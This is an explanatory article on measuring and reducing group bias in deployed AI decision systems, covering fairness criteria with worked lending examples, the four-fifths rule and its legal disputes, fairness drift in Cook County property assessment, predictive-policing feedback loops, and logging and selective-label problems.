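# Monitoring, Auditing and Retraining Deployed AI Systems to Reduce Bias

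## What bias in a deployed AI system means and how it is measured

Banks, employers, hospitals and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. These systems can treat some groups worse than others, for example by turning down more women than men who would have repaid a loan, or by flagging more harmless posts in one language than in another. Once a system is in use, organisations look for this bias and try to reduce it mainly by monitoring, auditing and retraining. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring differences between groups as the system is used to make decisions. In an audit, someone other than the system's builders examines it against a stated standard at a stated time. Retraining means fitting the system's model again, usually on newer data or with a changed objective.

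Researchers have traditionally checked fairness once, on a fixed set of data. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that real systems make decisions one after another while conditions change, sometimes because of the systems' own past decisions. If a bank tests its model on January's applicants, the results may be a poor guide to how the model treats applicants in autumn.

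### The system and its operators

A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past data. A bank's model might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. The deployed system is the model in real use, together with the software that fetches the income figure from another database, the threshold that turns the estimate into a yes or a no, and the loan officer who may overrule the result. Any of these parts can create a gap in outcomes between groups. If the software starts to miss earnings from self-employment, groups with many self-employed members will be refused more often, even though the model has not changed.

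The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system. The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers, two roles listed in guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. A bank that licenses a model is only the deployer, so the information needed to find bias is split between two organizations. The provider has the training data and can change the model, while the bank has the applicants' data, the threshold and, eventually, the repayment records.

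### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how a system treats them or how often it makes mistakes about them. Bias is a systematic disparity that people judge unfair by some standard, so measuring a disparity is not enough to establish bias.

In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) used a public EU database to compute the share of the Google Play Store's moderation decisions that software made automatically, for each day and language in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English content. For German it varied widely, often falling below 80% and approaching 100% at weekends. This is a disparity between language groups, but calling it bias would require knowing whether the software makes more mistakes than human moderators, and holding that a platform owes speakers of each language the same kind of review.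 Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators, but the automated share alone is not enough to confirm that.

### The basic rates

Most measures of disparity start by counting four kinds of case. For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 600 people in group A and 400 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the lender's system approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

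| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| All approvals | 560 | 440 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here the share who would repay. The selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the system predicts will repay, and the false positive rate is the same share among people who would not repay. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct, so for group A it is 480 divided by 560.

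"Positive" means that the system predicts the outcome will occur, whether or not that outcome is welcome. COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, so a false positive is a person the tool wrongly predicts will reoffend.

### Three criteria and one lender

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. In the usual notation, Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment), Ŷ is the system's prediction or decision (1 for approval), G is the group, and P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds.

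Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the condition must hold both for y = 1 and for y = 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so in practice one checks whether the two sides differ by less than a chosen tolerance, ε. Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalised odds, compares only the true positive rates.

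The lender satisfies equalised odds perfectly, since the rates are 80% and 80%, 20% and 20%. It fails demographic parity by 12 percentage points and predictive parity by 13. Both failures come from the base rates. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

precision = TPR × p / selection rate

For group A the first line gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and for group B 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. With the error rates equal and the base rates unequal, the other two measures have to come apart. (No adjustment of the system removes this conflict in general.)

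The two failures also point in opposite directions, so a campaigner for either group could quote a correct figure from the same table. Group B has the lower selection rate, but by precision the lender has been more generous to group B, because 27% of its approved applicants will default, against 14% in group A. The refusals also favor group B, since 120 of the 440 people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with only 80 of the 560 refused in group B.

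The choice of criterion depends partly on one's view of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance "irrespective of base rates or qualifications", as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) puts it, which to a lender can seem to mean ignoring the risk of default. Its defenders can answer that the base rates may themselves result from past unfairness. If group B repays less often because lenders used to offer it worse terms, a system can satisfy equalised odds and still perpetuate that disadvantage. Equalised odds measures errors against recorded outcomes, as *FairBED* (2026) stresses, so it can be no more reliable than those records. Predictive parity, which *FairBED* reports is becoming more common in healthcare, matters most to people who act on a prediction and want it to mean the same thing for every group.

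The choice also depends on what data exist. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends considering it where reliable outcome data are hard to obtain, as in employment, credit and criminal justice. The table above includes whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

### Calibration

Calibration concerns the score behind a yes-or-no decision, while the criteria so far concern the decision itself. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share s of the people who receive the score s have the outcome. For example, 90% of the applicants with a score of 0.9 should repay in each group. Researchers have sometimes confused calibration with predictive parity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the confusion to a difference in scope, since calibration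 applies to every score while predictive parity applies to a binary decision.

Suppose the lender's model gives only four scores, and that the lender approves everybody above 0.4.

| Score | Group A: applicants (would repay) | Group B: applicants (would repay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 (450) | 250 (225) |
| 0.5 | 60 (30) | 190 (95) |
| 0.3 | 380 (114) | 120 (36) |
| 0.1 | 60 (6) | 440 (44) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the totals match those in the first table, including the unequal precision. Precision differs because it averages over everyone above the threshold, and a larger share of group B's approvals are just above it. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.6 without changing the model, only the people with a score of 0.9 receive loans. Precision becomes 90% in both groups, so the system now satisfies predictive parity. But the true positive rate falls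 to 75% in group A and 56% in group B, so the system no longer satisfies equalised odds. The ratio of selection rates also drops from 0.79 to 0.5.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test for disparity uses that ratio. In 1978 four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines for the tests and other procedures employers use to select staff. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). People have since applied the ratio to many other decisions, including lending. The lender's ratio is 44 / 56 = 0.786, just below the four-fifths threshold. Eight more approvals in group B would raise it to 0.8.

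The guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb, since as few as eight loans can move a lender across it. Smaller differences may still count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender's gap of 12 points is more than five standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. With 50 applicants in each group, 28 approvals against 22 would give the same ratio of 0.786, but the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors, which often happens by chance.

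The legal consequences of a ratio below 0.8 are now disputed in the United States, so two sides can agree on the selection rates in a case and still disagree about whether there was discrimination. Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it measures something the job requires. The Justice Department rejected this reading in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that a disparity should create liability only where it supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It argues mainly that, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, employers who fear liability for effects alone will start to decide by race in order to fix their numbers. The opposing view goes back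 to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which held that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a test that shuts out Black applicants and has no significant relation to the work.

The EEOC may repeal the guidelines. Their repeal was on its list of planned rules in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The ratio will still be a useful calculation if that happens. In credit, the federal consumer finance regulator removed its own "effects test", effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that creditors can still be liable for effects under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

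### Rankings, advertisements and text

Some systems don't make yes-or-no decisions, so they need a different measure from the rates above. A search engine for job candidates, for example, ranks people, and recruiters look mostly at the top of the list. The usual measure for rankings is exposure, which gives each position less weight the further down the list it is. One common weight is 1 / log₂(position + 1), which is 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four places. If two members of group A hold the first two places and two members of group B hold the next two, each group makes up half the list, but group B receives only 57% as much exposure as group A.

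An ad platform's software chooses which users see a job advertisement, without those users applying for anything. The advertiser's own targeting can also skew the audience. To isolate the platform's effect, a tester can run two advertisements for similar jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compare who saw them.

Language models that write text pose a further difficulty because their answers have no obvious "positive" value. Testers therefore often use a correspondence test. They send the model pairs of requests that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare features of the answers, such as the salaries it suggests or the warmth of the references it writes. A person or another program has to score that warmth, and the scorer may be biased too.

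### The operating cycle

Measuring bias in a deployed system becomes useful when an organisation repeats the measurement and acts on it. The deployer records each decision, the version of the system that produced it, the later outcome and, where it can, the person's group. A program uses these records to measure the chosen disparities at intervals or after every decision. It raises an alarm under a stated rule, for example when the gap in true positive rates exceeds five points by more than chance would explain. Staff then diagnose the cause, which may be a broken data feed, a change in who applies, an update from the provider or the system's own earlier refusals. They correct what they can by repairing the feed, moving a threshold or retraining the model. Before releasing the corrected version, they test it for the disparity that set off the alarm and for new ones that the correction may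 have caused. After the release, recording starts again. Outside auditors can examine any of these steps, all of which depend on records that nobody has leaked or altered. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the field's open questions.

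## Why disparities change after a system is released

A lender that finds a wider gap between groups in autumn than in January has to work out where the change came from. Sometimes the world has moved: a large employer has closed, or house prices have risen faster in some districts than in others. Sometimes the system's own decisions have altered the people it judges or the records it learns from. The difference matters for the repair. If the world has moved, newer data will usually show what happened, and retraining on them may help. If the system has shaped the newer data, retraining on them can widen the gap. (Providers also change their models, as often happens with language models, but then the deployer has a new system rather than an old one in new conditions.)

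### When base rates change

The lender's system in the earlier example approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If a recession cuts group B's base rate from 40% to 30% and the model stays the same, 300 of every 1,000 applicants in group B would repay and 700 would not. The system would approve 240 of the 300 and 140 of the 700.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
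| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 38% |
| Ratio to group A's selection rate | 0.786 | 0.679 |
| Precision | 72.7% | 63.2% |

The lender still satisfies equalised odds, but it is now far below the four-fifths threshold. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that the same pattern holds for any fixed system if, within each group, the distribution of features among repayers and among non-repayers, P(X | Y, G), stays constant while the base rate, P(Y = 1 | G), changes. Because the system's decisions depend only on the features, it keeps approving the same share of repayers and the same share of non-repayers. As the base rate changes, the selection rate moves along a straight line with slope TPR − FPR. Here the slope is 0.6, so the selection rate falls by 6 points for every 10-point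 fall in the base rate. Precision follows a curve. It falls by 9.5 points when the base rate drops from 40% to 30%, and would fall by another 13 if the base rate dropped to 20%.

A lender that sets its thresholds to achieve demographic parity today will therefore lose it when base rates change. The proof has two exceptions: the system approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, which makes it useless, or the two groups' base rates change in exactly the proportion that keeps their selection rates equal. The four-fifths ratio can change even when the gap in percentage points does not. If both groups' base rates fall by 10 points, the selection rates become 50% and 38%, so the gap is still 12 points but the ratio drops from 0.786 to 0.76.

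The assumption about features fits a recession that leaves more people in group B with the debts and missed payments typical of defaulters. It does not fit a sudden factory closure that leaves 100 typical repayers in group B unable to repay. Their records when they apply look the same as before, so the system still approves 440 people and the selection rate stays at 44%. This time the false positive rate rises to 29%, because the system approves 200 of the 700 non-repayers, and precision falls to 55%. A steady selection rate is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed, and seeing which rates changed can help identify the cause.

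The recession also makes group B's scores too high. Half of the group's applicants with a score of 0.5 used to repay, but by Bayes' rule only 39% now would. If the lender corrects the scores and keeps its cut-off at 0.4, it will refuse all of these applicants. Group B's true positive rate will then drop from 80% to 56%, breaking the equalised odds that the recession had left intact.

### Property assessment in Cook County

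The clearest record of disparities changing in a deployed system comes from property tax in Cook County, Illinois. The county's assessor estimates the value of every home, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to that estimate. If cheap homes are overestimated relative to their market price, their owners pay more than their share. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measures this with a price slope, which relates the logarithm of the assessment ratio (assessed value divided by sale price) to the logarithm of the sale price. A slope of zero means cheap and expensive homes are treated equally. At a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a 27% lower assessment ratio.

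Until 2018 the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then made manual adjustments that they did not document. A new assessor then built a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees and uses much more detailed location data. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used this staggered timing to estimate the model's effect in Chicago, taking the change in the city's price slope after the 2021 revaluation and subtracting the change over the same quarters in suburbs where the new model was not yet in use. The subtraction removes countywide changes, assuming the slopes would otherwise have moved in parallel.

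In Chicago, the new model removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. The slope had been about −0.43 and rose by an average of 0.216 over the next two years. Liu estimates the relative tax saving for a $200,000 home, compared with a $543,000 home, at about $660 a year. The old regressions had overvalued cheap homes by pulling estimates towards the township average. The new model's average error was 28% of the sale price, down from 40%. The slope hardly changed in the northern suburbs, where the old values were already much more accurate. It also hardly changed in the southern suburbs, although assessments there had been as unequal as Chicago's in 2017.

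House prices explain much of the result in the south. Between 2017 and 2022 they nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Assessed values stay fixed between revaluations, so if the county had valued a $100,000 home at $120,000, the error disappeared once the home's price reached $120,000. While the 2017 values were still in force, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 without any action by the assessor's office. Liu calls this fairness drift, a term from a study of hospital models by Davis and colleagues.

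The boom then stalled in 2023, just as the new model arrived. Prices of the same homes in the cheapest neighbourhoods had risen by 19% in 2022 but rose by only 4% in 2023. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, which was too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising after the revaluation, so the same approach undervalued those neighbourhoods and made the reform look better. Liu compares how far each revaluation shifted the part of the slope that comes from differences between neighbourhoods. About half of the difference in that shift between Chicago and the south comes from the values the reform replaced, and about half from the new values.

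One weakness of the causal estimate for Chicago is that it compares only three regions. Liu's preferred tests give p-values of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis also accounts for neighbourhoods' racial make-up. The reform also changed the data and review procedures, not just the model. Liu measured the drift in the south without a comparison region, by recomputing the slope each year on fixed values, but a change in which homes came up for sale may explain part of the drift. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to a fixed schedule, and suggests starting one when the ratios for cheap and expensive homes diverge. Nobody has yet tested whether this trigger works better than an annual audit.

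### Patrols that produce their own evidence

House prices in Cook County would have changed whichever model the assessor used. But crime records depend on where police are sent, because officers find crime mostly where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that uses past records to decide where to send police. Their simplified model has one officer, two areas called A and B, and an urn of red and black balls. Each day goes as follows.

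1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red means a patrol in area A, and black means a patrol in area B.
2. In that area the officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of area A's share of crime and area A's share of future patrols.

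Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the chance of a patrol there rises from a half to two-thirds, and a second find in A raises it to three-quarters. Each new ball is a smaller part of the total, so A's share of the balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at one half. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The officer never learns that the areas have equal crime rates.

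When the urn starts with more balls, the split of patrols depends more on old records and less on chance. In the data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Even if those areas had equal crime rates, an urn that started from these records would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first.

Now let the rates differ slightly, at 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If the urn holds r red and b black balls, the next ball to go in is black with probability

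11b / (10r + 11b)

This is always greater than black's current share, b / (r + b), so the share of black balls tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100%. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give area B 52% of them.

The proof doesn't establish how fast the urn reaches its end point, and with rates this close it would be very slow. If chance played no part and the urn started with equal numbers, the number of black balls would have to grow about thirty-billion-fold before area A's share fell to a tenth. Over any realistic period, early luck and old records would distort the division of patrols more than the difference in rates would. The process is faster when the rates differ more or when older records are dropped. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, taken from estimates of drug use.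 They removed each ball with a 1% chance per round, to imitate software that trains only on recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the area with the higher rate came to receive all the patrols, although its share of crime justified only 57%.

Real police records also contain calls from residents, who report crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports have the same weight as crimes found by patrols, and both follow the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives Oakland's busier area 60% of patrols instead of 57%, and area B in the example with rates of 10% and 11% gets 53.6% instead of 52.4%. The loop still distorts the result, but it no longer runs away. PredPol, a commercial program that US police forces have used, did worse than the urn when Ensign and colleagues ran a version of it on the Oakland data for a simulated year. It seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback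 even with many residents' reports.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the program ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in area B. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols in area A, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol then settled around the true rates. The remedy works only if officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one area, the records will stay skewed after the correction.

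### Loans that change the borrower

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not crime itself. A loan can change the borrower, and therefore the facts that the next model learns from. Perdomo and colleagues published a general framework for such effects in 2020, called performative prediction. Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, each model θ produces its own later population, D(θ), so two models should be compared by how each performs on the population it would create. Nobody can observe that population before release. One common approach is to retrain repeatedly, each time on the population that the previous model produced.

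*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018; not the Liu who studied Cook County) had already simulated one round of this for credit. In the simulation, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance, 80%, to break even, because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns.

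If the bank lowers its threshold for one group below 80%, it loses money on the extra loans, but the borrowers still gain on average until the threshold reaches two-thirds. Below that, each further loan lowers the group's average score, and with enough of them the average ends up lower than if the bank had lent the group nothing. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in score against the share of the group that receives loans, and call this graph the outcome curve.

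Liu and colleagues placed several lending policies on this curve, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a bank maximised profit subject to equal selection rates, it lent so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. The score did not fall when the bank only maximised profit, or when it also had to equalise true positive rates. Equal selection rates did not lower the score either when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank then approved only a small share of each group. They also show that the risk is smaller if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, since it then lends the group too little to begin with.

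A fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to protect, but this result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions, which include the changes of 75 and 150 points and the treatment of refusal as harmless. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a training method that does not need a formula linking decisions to their later effects. It learns that link from records of what happened to people after an existing model's decisions, which a lender has only if someone followed up with those people.

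Using almost the same model of credit scores, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They asked whether a bank that gives fairness some weight can end up better off than one that gives it none, when each faces the population its own loans have produced. A loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. A little extra lending to the disadvantaged group therefore pays for itself. A bank that gives fairness little or no weight does worse than a fairer bank, and its applicants are no better off.

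If fairness means reducing harm to the worst-off group, this holds as long as repayment raises scores, because the bank never has to lend less to anyone. If fairness means making the groups equal, the bank may also start refusing members of the better-off group, so the claim also requires the bank's gains on one group to outweigh its losses on the other.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the example with a break-even point of 80%, loans just below that point can help both the bank and the borrower, while loans well below two-thirds hurt both. Valdrighi and colleagues warn those who monitor such a system that a model's accuracy can improve because borrowers have defaulted and become easier to classify. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that borrowers are doing better.

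### Models trained on the output of models

Many models now learn partly from labels, text or images that earlier models produced. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of models to study how this affects different groups. In one kind of chain, each classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor, so it was trained to treat the predecessor's mistakes as correct. In another, each image generator learned from its predecessor's images. Repeated training like this can cause model collapse, in which rare cases vanish from the output and the rest drifts towards the most common ones. If a minority group is rare in the data, its members are at risk of vanishing too.

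Wyllie and colleagues found that chains of models, each trained on synthetic data from earlier ones, could produce unfair results even when the original data were unbiased. The harm was smaller when they chose each training batch so that it represented all the groups. They also modelled a second process, in which people stop using a system that serves them badly, so later training data contain fewer of them. This can happen without synthetic data. When both processes ran together in an experiment on CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely.

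Later work on language models partly confirms these results. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions and then, for five rounds, on biographies the model had written. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the openings of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. After each round, they tested how well the model recognised men's and women's professions from real biographies. Their measure averages the squared differences between men's and women's true positive rates across professions, so lower is better.

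| Round | Continuing real openings | Writing from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

In both versions, the gender gap widened after one round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A team that monitored only general performance would have missed the change. The gap then kept growing, with some noise, when the model continued real openings. When it wrote from examples, the gap peaked in the second round and then shrank almost to its starting size. By then, the model's accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it did no better than guessing on the general knowledge test. The gap may have shrunk because the model had become worse for everyone, which would not make it fairer. The experiment used a single model with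 half a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how large models behave.

### When loops fade

A simple equation shows why some loops grow and others die away. Let g be the gap between two groups in one round of data. Suppose the system passes on a multiple, a, of that gap to the next round, and outside causes add a fixed amount, c:

next gap = a × g + c

Suppose each round multiplies the existing gap by a and adds c points. If a is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at c / (1 − a). With a = 0.5 and c = 2, a gap of 10 points shrinks towards 4. With a = 1.1 and the same c, it grows to 13 points, then to 16.3, and keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it. Real loops rarely follow the equation this closely, but in all of them it matters how much of the gap each round passes on to the next.

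Data from outside the loop reduce how much of a disparity is passed on, as residents' reports do in the urn model. For language models, Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which keeping enough human-written data prevented or weakened model collapse. But those studies concern the quality and variety of text, and it is less clear how much human data would hold a gender gap steady. In one version of their own experiment, every synthetic biography began with words a person had written, and the gap still grew.

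The growth of bias also depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data, as Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops*. Suppose that 70% of the nurses in a set of training captions are women, and that a model has to caption photographs in which the nurse's sex is unclear. If it writes "she" 70% of the time, the next training set will have about the same proportions. If it always picks the more likely word, it will write "she" every time, and the next model will learn from a set in which a larger share of the nurses are women.

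Nearly all of this evidence about feedback comes from proofs, simulations and laboratory experiments. The Oakland crime records and the 2003 credit scores are real, but the urn model did not direct any police patrols and the loans were simulated. Wyllie and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues trained real models, but in feedback loops built for their experiments. The disparity in a real system in Cook County changed by nearly a fifth between two revaluations. House prices caused that change, so the case supports the claim that fairness drifts but provides little evidence about feedback.

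There is some evidence of feedback loops in the real world. Wyllie and colleagues mention image searches for baby peacocks, where unrealistic generated pictures crowd out photographs of the real birds. They also cite maps from the 1930s on which a US federal agency marked Black and Jewish neighbourhoods as poor risks. Banks and government probably used the maps to decide where to lend, which held back home ownership in those neighbourhoods and so helped to make the ratings come true. Neither example measures how much of a disparity the loop itself produced. That is hard to measure because the loop affects which data are collected. Police, for example, do not know how much crime they would have found on streets they did not patrol.

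## Recording decisions, outcomes and group membership

Lenders have a similar gap in their records, which limits any later check for bias. A lender can record each decision immediately, but it may not learn the outcome for years, if ever, and the law may forbid it to ask which group an applicant belongs to.

### One log entry

Suppose a self-employed woman in group B applies for a loan. The software that fetches her income misses her self-employed earnings, so the model gives her a score of 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4. A loan officer notices the missing earnings and approves the loan anyway, and she repays it. A complete log entry for her would look like this.

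| Field | Entry | What the lender cannot work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42 | Whether the decision came before or after a fault or a change in the market |
| Inputs | Income of $1,900 a month, debts, payment history, as the model received them | Whether wrong data caused the low score |
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether an update changed how the system treats group B |
| Score | 0.3 | Whether scores are calibrated, and how a different threshold would have worked |
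| Threshold | 0.4 | Whether the gap comes from the model or from the cut-off |
| Human override | Refusal changed to approval; reason: missing income | Whether staff are widening or narrowing the model's gap |
| Final decision | Approved | The selection rate |
| Key | Application 20417 | Whether she repaid, and which group she belongs to |

If a loan officer approved a group B applicant whom the model had rejected, but the log left out the override, the applicant would count as an approval by the model. Many such overrides would make the model's selection rate for group B look higher than it is, and the gap between groups would appear only when the lender cut back on manual review. If the log left out the final decision instead, the applicant would count as a refusal, and the lender would overstate the harm that reached applicants.

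The entry can refer to inputs stored in another database, provided that nobody overwrites them. If it only points to the customer's current file, that file will show her full income once engineers have repaired the feed. Someone who investigates the refusal later would find a good income and a low score, with nothing to explain the mismatch.

A language model needs a few more fields. If one summarises applications for the loan officer, the log should hold the version of the prompt (the instructions sent with each application), any documents added to it, and the summary itself. Running the same prompt again may not reproduce the summary, because AI outputs can vary under the same input conditions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out. They also list logging across distributed infrastructure among the problems that practitioners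 face. A score may sit on the provider's servers, the threshold in the bank's own software and the repayments in an accounts system, so all of these need to store the same key. The key also lets the bank keep applicants' groups in a separate table that loan officers cannot open. (Protecting the log itself from leaks and tampering is a subject of its own.)

### Outcomes that arrive late

A lender may have to wait three years to learn the final outcome of a three-year loan. If the lender counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as repaid, newer loans will look safer than older ones, and so will any group whose loans are newer on average.

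For example, suppose that 20% of loans in each group eventually default and that half of the defaults happen in the first year. If group A's loans have all reached the end of their terms, but group B's are all one year old because the bank has only recently opened branches in that group's districts, the log will show default rates of 20% for group A and 10% for group B. The bank could wrongly conclude that it has been too strict with group B.

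The usual remedy is to compare loans at the same age, for instance by counting defaults within 12 months of each loan. This makes the groups comparable, but the lender can then check only decisions that are at least a year old. The method also assumes that early defaults represent later ones equally well in both groups. In the meantime, a monitor can follow selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes.

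### Outcomes that never arrive

Outcome data are selective when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on release. The paper also cites credit research in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of accuracy and fairness among all applicants.

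The lender in the earlier example approved 1,000 of its 2,000 applicants. If no officer overrides the system, the log holds outcomes only for those 1,000. The system's true positive rate, calculated from them, is 100% in both groups, because the system approved everyone whose repayment the lender could observe. Few analysts would trust that figure, but they might well use the same 1,000 people to test a stricter threshold of 0.6.

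| Threshold of 0.6 | Group A: log | Group A: all applicants | Group B: log | Group B: all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 93.8% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| False positive rate | 62.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Calculated from the log, the gap in true positive rates is 23 points instead of 19, and the gap in false positive rates is five times too large. Precision is correct because it concerns only people above the new threshold, all of whom the lender had approved. With a looser threshold, precision would be unknown. Selection rates are correct in either case, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves demographic parity out of its analysis.

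A lender that wants error rates for all applicants has to make up for the missing outcomes. The most cautious way is to calculate the rates under every possibility. If none of the 440 people refused in group A would have repaid, the group's true positive rate is 480 out of 480, or 100%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 480 out of 920, or 52%. For group B the range is 36% to 100%, so the gap between the groups could be anything from 48 points in B's favour to 64 points in A's. Assumptions narrow the range. If the lender has good reason to think that between 10% and 30% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap lies between 7 points in B's favour and 26 in A's. Both ranges include the true gap, which is zero, but they also include gaps in either direction, so the lender still could not say which group the system favours. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic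 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends this approach to comparisons between sets of possible models, where the same assumed outcomes have to apply to every model.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions gives a single answer. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a model that estimates each refused applicant's chance of repaying from their features and group. In this example, the lender's own scores are calibrated, so they correctly predict that 120 of the people refused in group A and 80 of those refused in group B would have repaid. However, the lender approved nobody with a score of 0.3 or 0.1, so it cannot use its log to check that these scores are calibrated. Learning to predict repayment from approved applicants also requires assuming that refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. That assumption fails if the officers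 who made past decisions saw something important that they did not record.

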